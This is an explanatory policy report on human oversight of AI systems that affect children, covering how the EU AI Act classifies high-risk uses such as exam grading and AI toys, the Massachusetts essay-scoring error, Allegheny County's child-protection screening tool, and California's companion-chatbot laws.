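# Human review of high-risk AI that affects children: what the law requires and what the evidence shows

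## What human review means and where AI affects children

Human review of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks what an AI system produces, or how it behaves, and can intervene. Lawmakers tend to ask for it where a mistake could do serious harm, as it could to children (people under 18, unless a law sets another age). Some AI systems that affect children mark their exams or help a county decide whether to investigate a family. Others are products that children use themselves, especially chatbots. Several laws put stricter duties on certain systems because of their use, product type or potential harm. These are usually called high-risk AI systems, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the ones the Act covers.

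Human oversight is the general term for any arrangement that lets people watch, correct or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a job that an organisation must deliberately assign to someone, so merely being present would not count. The paper judges oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, lists four conditions: the overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, real authority to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job.

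It is easy to set up human oversight without giving it the authority to change how a system is used. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

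### Three kinds of check

The phrase "a human checks it" can describe three jobs that differ in what the person sees and can change.

In case review, a person examines one output, conversation or decision and decides what happens next. The reviewer sees the details of one child's situation and can change the outcome for that child, but usually cannot see whether the same error is affecting many other children.

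In continuous oversight, staff monitor error rates, alerts and complaints while the system runs, and they can pause it, change its settings or send it back for retraining. They may do this without reading any individual child's file.

An audit is a check of a whole product or company against set criteria, done by people who do not run the product. Auditors look at test results, records and procedures. They ordinarily report their findings and leave it to the company or a regulator to act.

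Gaube and colleagues propose a similar division into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. The two divisions don't match exactly, because a compliance officer may well work for the organisation that runs the system, while an auditor as defined here does not. More usefully, they argue that the layers have to pass information to one another. A reviewer who corrects the same fault forty times a week helps forty children, but the fault remains unless someone who can repair the system hears about it.

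### In the loop and on the loop

A person overseeing an AI system is often described as "in the loop" or "on the loop." *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. The person is in the loop if no decision can be made without them, and on the loop if the system can decide without them but they can stop or redirect the process.

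Two programs can look almost the same on a screen even though one acts only after a person approves its suggestion and the other acts after a short interval unless a person vetoes it. They behave alike when the operator is attentive, but if the operator is away, only the second program acts, and it carries out every suggestion.

The timing of human review also affects what it can change. A reviewer watching live can still stop an output, while one who reads the logs afterwards can only change what the system does in future. People can also set limits before the system runs, for instance by specifying actions it may never take.

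Baum and Laux argue that having a person approve every decision ("in the loop") may often protect people no better than having a person monitor the system and intervene when needed ("on the loop"). Someone who clicks "approve" without thinking provides no oversight, while a well-prepared monitor may catch many problems. The argument is conceptual and they do not measure anything, but it is reason enough not to treat "a human makes the final decision" as evidence of safety.

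### When an institution decides about a child

In the first of the two situations involving children, a school, exam board or public agency uses AI to reach a decision about a child. The child may never use the system or know that it exists.

Massachusetts uses computers to help score essays in its state school tests, with two different forms of human review. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained people re-read 10% of them. For most of these essays, the computer's score stands unless someone steps in. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the computer and one from a person.

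In 2025 the automated scoring gave incorrect scores to about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays, Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that pupils' scores did not match their essays. One essay had received zero out of seven, and the district's assistant superintendent re-rated it as a six. The teacher could raise this because the state sends preliminary results to districts and gives them a period to report problems. The testing contractor then rescored the affected essays, and the score distributions of randomly selected batches were reviewed again.

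Here, case review came first and prompted oversight of the running system. That order is a little uncomfortable. If the tenth of essays that were re-read had been drawn at random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores, yet the state education department said it learned of the fault during the reporting period.

In child-protection screening, human review comes earlier in the process. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, when someone reports suspected abuse or neglect. The model uses county records to estimate the likelihood that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A call screener gets a score from 1 to 20 and decides, with a supervisor, whether the county should investigate.

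For some families, the screener sees a label instead of a score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" label and pre-selects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven, it shows a "low-risk protocol" label and pre-selects no investigation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do, but accepting the default takes less effort.

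By design, the investigator who later visits the family never sees the score, so the second human judgement does not start from the machine's estimate. Baum and Laux worry about someone without this distance, who has to act for the process to run and is also supposed to oversee it. They propose an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services practises continuous oversight by analysing its own data, and it has changed the screening rules over time. It also commissioned outside evaluations of how staff used the tool and what effect it had. The department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists these evaluations alongside an independent ethical analysis. The evaluations come closest to an audit, although the county chose and paid the evaluators.

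### When a child uses the product

In the other situation no institution is deciding anything. A child opens an app and starts typing.

Much of this use is for schoolwork, but not all. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), 35% of children who use chatbots said that chatting with one feels like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children, and 12% of child users said they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak with. Small percentages of such a large group are still many children, and some of them may tell only a chatbot that something is wrong.

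If a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she has stopped eating, it replies within seconds, without a person approving the reply. Requiring approval for every message would more or less eliminate the product, so a human gate is unrealistic for ordinary conversation. Case review can begin only if something brings the exchange to a reviewer's attention. This is usually a flag, an automatic signal that a conversation, image or case may need attention. The reviewer might read the exchange minutes or days after she has received the reply.

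Other staff at the company could notice that replies in conversations about eating have been worse since the last update, and reverse it. Months later, an outside auditor could open test accounts registered to a 14-year-old and count the dangerous answers. The auditor might learn a lot about the product without ever seeing this girl's conversation.

EU law calls the organisation that develops an AI system the "provider" and the one that uses it under its own authority the "deployer". In Allegheny, the deployer is a county department with trained screeners. When a teenager uses an AI product at home, there is no such body to review what it does, so any human review depends mostly on the company that offers the product.

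### How to count the mistakes

Any check, whether by software or a person, can miss danger or flag danger that is not there. Three measures distinguish these errors. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually dangerous.

An invented example shows why all three are necessary. Take 10,000 conversations, of which 20 involve a child in real danger, and a filter with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 18 of the 20. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless conversations. A reviewer therefore receives some 118 flags, of which 18 are real, and precision is about 15%:

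18 ÷ (18 + 100) ≈ 0.15

The filter performs acceptably by ordinary standards, but its precision is low because dangerous conversations are rare. If 200 of the 10,000 conversations were dangerous, the same filter would have a precision of about 65%. When real cases are scarce, reviewers will spend most of their day on false alarms, and a company that reports only the filter's sensitivity doesn't disclose this.

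Sensitivity is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on cases that nobody flagged and, in most systems, nobody reads. One way to find missed cases is to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. Measuring sensitivity also requires an agreed way to tell which cases were dangerous. Allegheny's model uses removal from home, so a low score for a child who was harmed but stayed at home would count as correct.

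Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Experiments have found it even among experienced radiologists. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system recommended. A high override rate can be judged only by later outcomes, because reviewers may be correcting errors or introducing them.

### Why children are a harder case

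A reviewer often does not know that the user is a child. Children give false ages online, and it has become harder to measure how many do. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, ran a survey to estimate the share of children whose profiles make them look older, but it cancelled the release of *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* because the method is no longer feasible. If a company's safeguards for minors depend on a stated birth date, a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 may not get any of them.

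A system of review also cannot depend on children to complain. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021), which advises governments on applying the children's rights convention online, gives several reasons: children and their parents may not know that anyone has violated the child's rights, a complaint may mean disclosing something private, and children fear reprisals or exclusion by other children. In Lowell it was a teacher who spoke up about the essays. No teacher sees a private conversation with a chatbot, and often no parent does either. About 64% of the teenagers in the Pew survey said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said that their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*.

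Reviewers who find a child in trouble also have to decide whom to tell. For most children the obvious person is a parent, but for some the parent is the cause of the trouble. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants governments to support parents in protecting children online. It also warns that privacy may be vital where a parent threatens the child's safety, and that careless monitoring can keep a child from reaching a helpline. A reviewer who has seen only one worrying conversation may have little evidence of whether the child is safe at home. If the parents are messaged automatically, nobody considers that question before they are told.

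### From classification to audit

The EDPS (2026) advises that oversight should become more formal and more robust as the risk to people rises, so the first step is to decide which systems need human review. A law does this by classifying systems by purpose or by product, and the class determines who is legally required to check what. Once a system is running, dangerous cases must be flagged among many harmless ones, and a person must judge whether each flag is right. If it is, the reviewer escalates the case to a parent, a crisis service, a school or the police. The last step is an audit of the whole product, including the cases that were never flagged.

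## High risk by purpose: schools, public services and other listed uses

Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk class depends mainly on what it is for. The provider classifies the system before it goes on sale, according to the purpose stated in the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. The number of children who use the system rarely affects its class.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, so individual examples may still change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on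 AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July.

### The order of the test

A provider has four questions to answer.

1. Does Article 5 prohibit the system? If it does, the class no longer matters.
2. Is the system part of a regulated product? Article 6(1) makes it high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or is such a product itself, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body).
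3. Does Annex III list the system's purpose? The annex covers eight areas, including education, public services and migration, and names particular uses in each.
4. If Annex III lists it, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply?

Two of the prohibitions in Article 5 matter especially for children. The first bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour, by design or in effect, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A game that coaxes a nine-year-old into buying coins may well exploit her age, but losing a few euros of pocket money would hardly count as significant harm. The second bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European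 Commission's *AI Act* overview.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that are used in connection with a sensitive decision but do not materially influence it. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting school applications by year group, and preparatory tasks, such as indexing or translating files. It also covers tools that improve work a person has already finished or detect patterns in past human decisions. A system needs to fit only one of these descriptions, and the provider assesses this itself. The Commission wants providers to read the exemption narrowly. Scoring applicants does not count as a narrow procedural task, and recommending an outcome in a particular case does not count as preparatory.

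The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, behaviour or health. Most software that assesses pupils does this, so companies that sell it will probably get little use from the exemption.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class either. The Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot alter the system's purpose, and that human oversight is already required of high-risk systems. The reviewer's role can matter only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. Software that recommends a pupil's course level is high-risk even though teachers can override it. The case against high-risk classification is even weaker if the reviewer cannot overturn the output. If a nominal reviewer were enough,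 providers could avoid the high-risk rules by appointing one.

High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers must meet requirements on accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Under Article 9(9), providers must also consider, when managing risks, whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18, given its intended purpose. The article sets no standard for what providers should do after considering this. The duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so a company whose product is not high-risk does not have it, however many children use the product.

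### Schools and exams

Annex III has four entries for education, which apply at all levels. For each entry, the European Commission gives examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

| Purpose in Annex III | High-risk | Outside the class |
|---|---|---|
| Admission or assignment to a school or course | Assigning pupils to public schools by address, siblings and capacity | Suggesting degree programmes to pupils who are deciding where to apply |
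| Evaluating learning outcomes | Proposing grades that count towards a final result | Giving a learner feedback on pronunciation |
| Assessing the right level of education | Recommending a placement for a pupil with special needs | Suggesting next year's courses to students, for their own use |
| Monitoring tests for prohibited behaviour | Analysing faces and keystrokes during a certification exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |

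Whether software is high-risk depends mostly on whether an institution uses its output to decide something about the pupil, so the same software's classification can change with its use. A learning assistant that gives a pupil feedback is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if its reports include grades and the teacher uses them for the end-of-year mark. A language app that a pupil uses by choice is not high-risk unless it leads to a recognised certificate.

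The special-needs example probably has the highest stakes for an individual child. Such a tool might combine IQ tests, psychologists' reports and medical history to recommend where a pupil should be taught and how much support they should get. A mistake could affect years of schooling, and the child and parents may be unable to tell which record caused it.

Some of the other examples are less convincing. The Commission leaves out software that watches corridors and cafeterias for bullying, because pupils are not taking exams there. That software could still be high-risk if it identifies people remotely from their faces. The same reasoning would seem to leave out software that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm. A mistaken alert about self-harm could harm a pupil more than a wrong mark in one test, but the education entries do not rank uses by how much harm a mistake could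 do.

The Commission also exempts a tool that a human proctor uses after becoming suspicious of a student during an online test. The tool analyses keystrokes and mouse movements and reports whether the behaviour is consistent with cheating. In the Commission's view, this improves a human activity that is already complete. But at that point the proctor only has a suspicion and hasn't made a decision. Judging whether a student's behaviour looks dishonest also seems to be profiling, which would rule out the exemption. If the example stays in the final guidelines, providers of exam-monitoring software could try to avoid the high-risk classification by having a person raise the suspicion first.

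### An essay-grading tool

Suppose an education ministry buys software that marks exam essays, and the marks count towards pupils' final grades. Article 5 does not prohibit this, provided the software is not used to infer the pupils' emotions. No product law in Annex I applies. But Annex III lists evaluating learning outcomes, so the provider must check whether the exemption applies.

The marking software is high-risk even if a teacher confirms every mark. It does more than prepare the teacher's decision, because a proposed mark is already an evaluation of one pupil's work. It also uses personal data to evaluate the pupil's performance, which is profiling.

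Having people re-read every essay, rather than only a sample as in Massachusetts, might protect pupils better, but the system would still be classed as high-risk.

Some education software can avoid the high-risk classification. Software that only comments on drafts is outside the education entry. A calculator that averages marks teachers have already given can be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption can also cover software that compares a teacher's finished marking with earlier marking and flags anomalies, as long as a person investigates before any grade changes.

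### Benefits, borders and emotions

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A child is seldom the applicant but loses out when the family's support stops. The entry also covers private companies acting on an authority's behalf, so an authority cannot avoid the rules by outsourcing the work. A tool that only shows a caseworker the relevant legal provisions could be exempt because its task is preparatory.

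Annex III does not name child-protection screening. If a European authority copied Allegheny County's model, lawyers could argue over whether a score used to help decide on an investigation concerns access to a public service. Annex III also lists assessments of a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, but only under law enforcement. Neither entry clearly covers child-protection screening, which is an odd gap in a list meant to protect fundamental rights, given what is at stake for the family.

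The migration entries cover lie detectors and similar tools, risk assessments of people who want to enter or stay, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and identifying people by means other than checking travel documents. All of these could be used on a child. Software that estimates whether an asylum seeker is under 18 would presumably count as help with examining the application, although the entry does not mention age. The Commission would exempt software that scans visa files into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, as long as it does not rank the documents or label them as more or less useful. Other EU or national law may still forbid a listed use.

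Emotion recognition outside schools and workplaces is generally high-risk but not banned. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that infers a girl's mood from her voice is therefore normally illegal at school but high-risk at home. A chatbot that infers her mood from what she types appears to be neither banned nor high-risk.

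### An AI toy

A plush bear for six-year-olds that contains a microphone, a speaker and a language model is harder to classify than the essay tool. It is legal unless it manipulates children or exploits their age in a way that meets the conditions of Article 5. Toy safety law is listed in Annex I, so whether the bear is high-risk depends partly on whether it needs a third-party assessment.

Toy manufacturers can check some products themselves if they apply harmonised standards (officially recognised technical specifications) that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, they need an outside body. The Commission's position is that checking a toy in-house does not keep its AI out of the high-risk class. It cites a recital in the EU's 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, under which the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect the class. A toy can therefore satisfy this part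 of the test without any outside body examining it.

Under an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, an assessment required only because of risks such as radio interference does not count towards high-risk status, so a Wi-Fi connection alone won't make the bear's AI high-risk.

The manufacturer must then ask whether the AI is a safety component, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or that its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives AI that recommends music in a connected toy as an example of what is not a safety component, since a poor recommendation would not harm anyone. The amended Act also excludes AI used solely for convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

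The bear's conversation is meant for fun, not safety, but a language model could tell a six-year-old how to light a match. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as failures if the danger is more than theoretical, and it counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. On that reading, there is a good argument that the bear's AI is a safety component and therefore high-risk.

The argument is weaker if nothing in the bear has failed or malfunctioned, as when a child becomes so attached to it that she stops playing with other children. A regulator could try to argue that the AI system is itself the toy, and so doesn't need to be a safety component. But the Commission reserves that category for AI that a company markets independently, that has its own purpose, and that product law regulates directly, so it is unclear whether the bear's software would qualify. The classification is clearer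 if the bear infers the child's mood from her voice, because Annex III lists emotion recognition.

### New dates and a new prohibition

The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products in Annex I from 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said this was mainly because technical standards and national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

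The high-risk rules will therefore not protect a pupil whose exam is marked by software in spring 2027, even if the software is clearly high-risk. Some older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. The Commission explains that the Act covers systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January.

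The amendment also added a prohibition that took effect much sooner, on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, with no exception for consent.

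A provider may not market a system intended to produce such material. It also may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material without significant technical modification, if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council say these safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

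When a pupil uses an app to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph, the part of the ban that covers providers is likely to matter most. The pupil would normally not count as a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law may still apply to the pupil, but the question under the Act is whether the company should have prevented the app from making such images.

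### A general chatbot and a 14-year-old

A 14-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework, for jokes and, late at night, to talk about not wanting to eat. The Article 5 prohibitions apply to the chatbot, including the new prohibition if the chatbot can make images. If its replies exploited her age, materially distorted her behaviour and led to significant harm, the provider could have breached Article 5. Someone would have to establish all three, probably after the harm.

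An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk. It is not a toy or any other product under Annex I, and Annex III has no entry for conversation, companionship or emotional support. Helping with homework does not make it high-risk either, because the Commission excludes tools that students choose to use for informal learning. The exemption is irrelevant because the chatbot is not listed in Annex III. Article 50 still requires the provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but this duty is much lighter than those for the essay-grading tool.

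However, the Commission says that if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A chatbot promoted to teachers for marking final exams could therefore be classed as high-risk. Its provider would then have to consider effects on under-18s, but because teachers might use the chatbot for grading, not because of the girl's late-night conversations with it.

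If a provider has kept its chatbot out of the high-risk class and a school turns it into a grading tool, the school may take on the provider's duties because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose.

When a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility, with a few exceptions, for enforcing the Act against it as the provider. This lets one regulator oversee a product used across the EU, but the AI Office has no high-risk duties to enforce if the chatbot is not classified as high-risk.

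### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a list. It classes AI as "high-impact" if it may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed field. These fields include the evaluation of pupils from preschool to secondary school, and public bodies' decisions that affect people, such as whether they qualify for a service. The list has no separate entries for school admission, placement or exam monitoring, and its education entry does not cover universities. The government can add fields by decree.

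Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone gets, or on the cost or terms of, such things as education, essential government services, health care and housing. Lawmakers postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect, and its duties have remained in dispute, but the definition is still a useful contrast. Under it, a person assessing a school's software would ask how much the output contributed to a decision about a pupil, whereas under the EU test they would first ask what the provider says the software is for.

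The essay-grading tool would be high-impact in Korea if schools used it to evaluate pupils. Under Colorado's 2024 definition, it would be high-risk only if the grade substantially affected a decision about something like enrolment. Neither definition covers the 14-year-old's conversation, because the chatbot is not evaluating her as a pupil and nobody is deciding whether to give her anything.

### The argument over lists

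From a children's-rights point of view, a list of purposes is the wrong starting point. In its general comment on the digital environment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says the best interests of every child should be a primary consideration in how governments regulate digital services and how companies design them. Applied to AI, that would mean starting with which systems children use and how those systems affect them. The EU's high-risk test depends instead on the purpose the provider intended. A tool that ranks applicants to a small vocational course is therefore high-risk, while a chatbot that millions of teenagers talk to usually is not, so the duty to consider people under 18 usually doesn't apply to it.

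Roeingh (2026) argues in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the drafters of the AI Act did not have people's relationships with conversational AI in mind. The Act was built largely around decisions and physical safety, but months of ordinary conversation can harm a child even if the system makes no decisions and no component fails.

The reasons for defining high-risk AI by a list of uses are mostly practical. Providers need to know their duties before they sell a system, and regulators can check its stated purpose against its instructions and advertising without waiting for children to get hurt. The Commission also stresses that a short, exhaustive list is proportionate because it spares most systems from rules written for the most sensitive uses. If use by children were enough to make a system high-risk, the category would include spellcheckers and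 drawing apps.

A test based on harm would also need a way to recognise the harm. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for dependency when it may emerge only over time. A test based on purpose, such as whether software marks exams, doesn't require answers to these questions.

These are good reasons to keep the list for institutional decisions, but weaker reasons to rely on it to protect children from products they use themselves, because the provider's stated purpose is a poor guide to their danger. The Commission cannot easily close this gap. It reviews the list every year, but Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas, and companionship at home does not obviously belong to any of them.

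The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026 is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. According to Roeingh, it would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. The proposed duties would depend on the kind of product and on children's access to it, not on whether its use is listed in Annex III.

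## High risk by product: companion chatbots

California and China already have laws of the kind the EU is still debating. They place extra duties on whoever offers a certain type of product because of what it can do to its users, especially children. The duties apply whether or not the product marks exams or makes other decisions about a child. Chatbots that meet the definition in California's law face much stricter rules than other chatbots, so the effect is similar to a "high-risk" label, though the law never uses that term for them.

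California's law is SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It protects everyone under 18 and imposes duties on operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

SB 1119 takes its definition of a companion chatbot from an earlier Californian law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025). The definition covers an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like traits and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations.

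The EU's list classifies systems starting from the provider's stated purpose. In California, a product can count as a companion chatbot if a user, such as a lonely 15-year-old, can use it as one, even if the company never advertised it that way. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen, conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. On their reading, a system qualifies if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to.

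The definition excludes three kinds of product, each on narrow terms:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to stir the user's emotions

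The talking bear that was hard to classify in the EU would probably count as a companion chatbot in California. It is a speaker with a voice interface, but a toy that greets a six-year-old by name and remembers her birthday is likely to elicit an emotional response from her.

SB 1119 adds two exclusions of its own, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Colleges and universities are not operators when they offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, but primary and secondary schools have no such exclusion. Employers that provide a chatbot only to their own staff are also not operators.

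### Check ages or protect everyone

An operator must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to all users.

A chatbot app usually gets the user's age from the device. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, operating systems collect a user's age at account setup, and the app's developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). The law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range. The signal may be missing when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser. The operator must then reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the Attorney General's proposed rules under that law would accept facial age estimation, government identification and some cryptographic methods,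 but not a user's own statement of age.

The device signal can be no more accurate than the age someone entered at setup. If a 12-year-old is given her brother's phone with his account still on it, the chatbot may receive a signal that she is an adult.

Applying the children's default settings to every user would avoid age checks but restrict adults who use a general assistant. The settings turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and they limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Normally only a parent can change them. An operator that doesn't check ages must leave them in place until it actually knows that a user is not a child, so adults whose age it doesn't know would also have to stop after two hours. Most large companies will probably check ages instead.

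Operators can also bar children. They must then determine users' ages and publish a description of how they do it, but they are exempt from the risk assessment and the rules on designing for children. This is reasonable if the age check works, but a child who gets past it will be using a product that nobody had to assess for children.

### Assessing the risks before release

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. An update counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. The assessment must deal with four harms that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

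1. physical or financial harm, if it is reasonably foreseeable
2. psychological or emotional harm, if it is also foreseeable and would be severe for a "reasonable child"
3. violations of privacy rights under state or federal law, if they are highly offensive
4. unlawful discrimination

The second harm will probably cause the most argument. A "reasonable child" is presumably an ordinary one, but the children most at risk from a chatbot may be those who are already isolated or ill. An operator could argue that a conversation that badly hurt one of them would not have hurt a reasonable child.

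The operator must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe its methods, including the public benchmarks it consulted and any tests of its own. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must also name the child-safety experts or organisations it consulted on new methods and take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it identified.

There is no minimum number of tests and no pass mark, so an operator may run few tests and find little to mitigate. The operator doesn't have to publish the assessment or file it with the state, although independent auditors will later check compliance. It must publish a child safety policy that describes, at a high level, how the chatbot is designed to prevent the four harms.

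Earlier versions of the bill were stricter in some respects. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an April version that required operators to repeat the assessment every year and consider how likely each harm was and how the risks differed by age and stage of development. CalMatters (2026) records a later version that also required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor. The final law has no such general duty, so a prosecutor must show that the operator broke a more specific rule, such as the duty to mitigate a risk it had identified. The change from annual to pre-release assessment looks like an improvement, though, because under an annual rule a harmful update could reach children months before anyone had to assess it.

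Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over a breach of the main design rules, but not over a missing risk assessment.

### The two bills of 2025

SB 243, the source of the definition, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. If an operator knew that a user was a minor, it also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct. An operator could avoid these extra duties by not finding out its users' ages. SB 1119 closes that loophole by requiring operators to determine users' ages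 or protect everyone.

SB 1119 also deletes the three duties towards known minors. As the text is written, they lapse on 1 January 2027 and their replacements start on 1 July, so neither would apply for six months.

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and on the same day vetoed a more ambitious bill, AB 1064. The April 2025 draft of AB 1064 covered any AI system that children were highly likely to use, that processed their personal information or that was applied directly to them (AGORA, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act April 2025*, 2025). A new state board would have sorted these products into four tiers by weighing foreseeable harms against benefits.

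| Tier in the April 2025 draft | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harms likely outweigh benefits | A companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause a harmful emotional attachment; software that assesses a child's emotional state, with medical exceptions |
| High | Benefits may outweigh harms | Pupil admission, placement and grading; exam monitoring; advertising targeted at children |
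| Moderate | Benefits reasonably outweigh harms | None named |
| Low | Few, if any, foreseeable harms | None named |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the scheme as modelled on the EU AI Act, and the school uses in the high tier closely follow the EU's list. But the draft's starting point was whether a product affected children, as it would be in a children's-rights approach, so one law would have covered both essay-grading tools and chatbots used at home.

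The bill later dropped its tiers. By the summer it had become a ban on certain high-risk systems for children, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and by September it dealt only with companion chatbots. The final text, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), defined these more narrowly than SB 243 did. It covered only chatbots that remembered earlier sessions to personalise their replies, asked emotional questions without prompting, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. An operator could offer such a chatbot to a child only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of several kinds of conduct, including encouraging self-harm, giving unsupervised therapy and engaging in sexual interactions.

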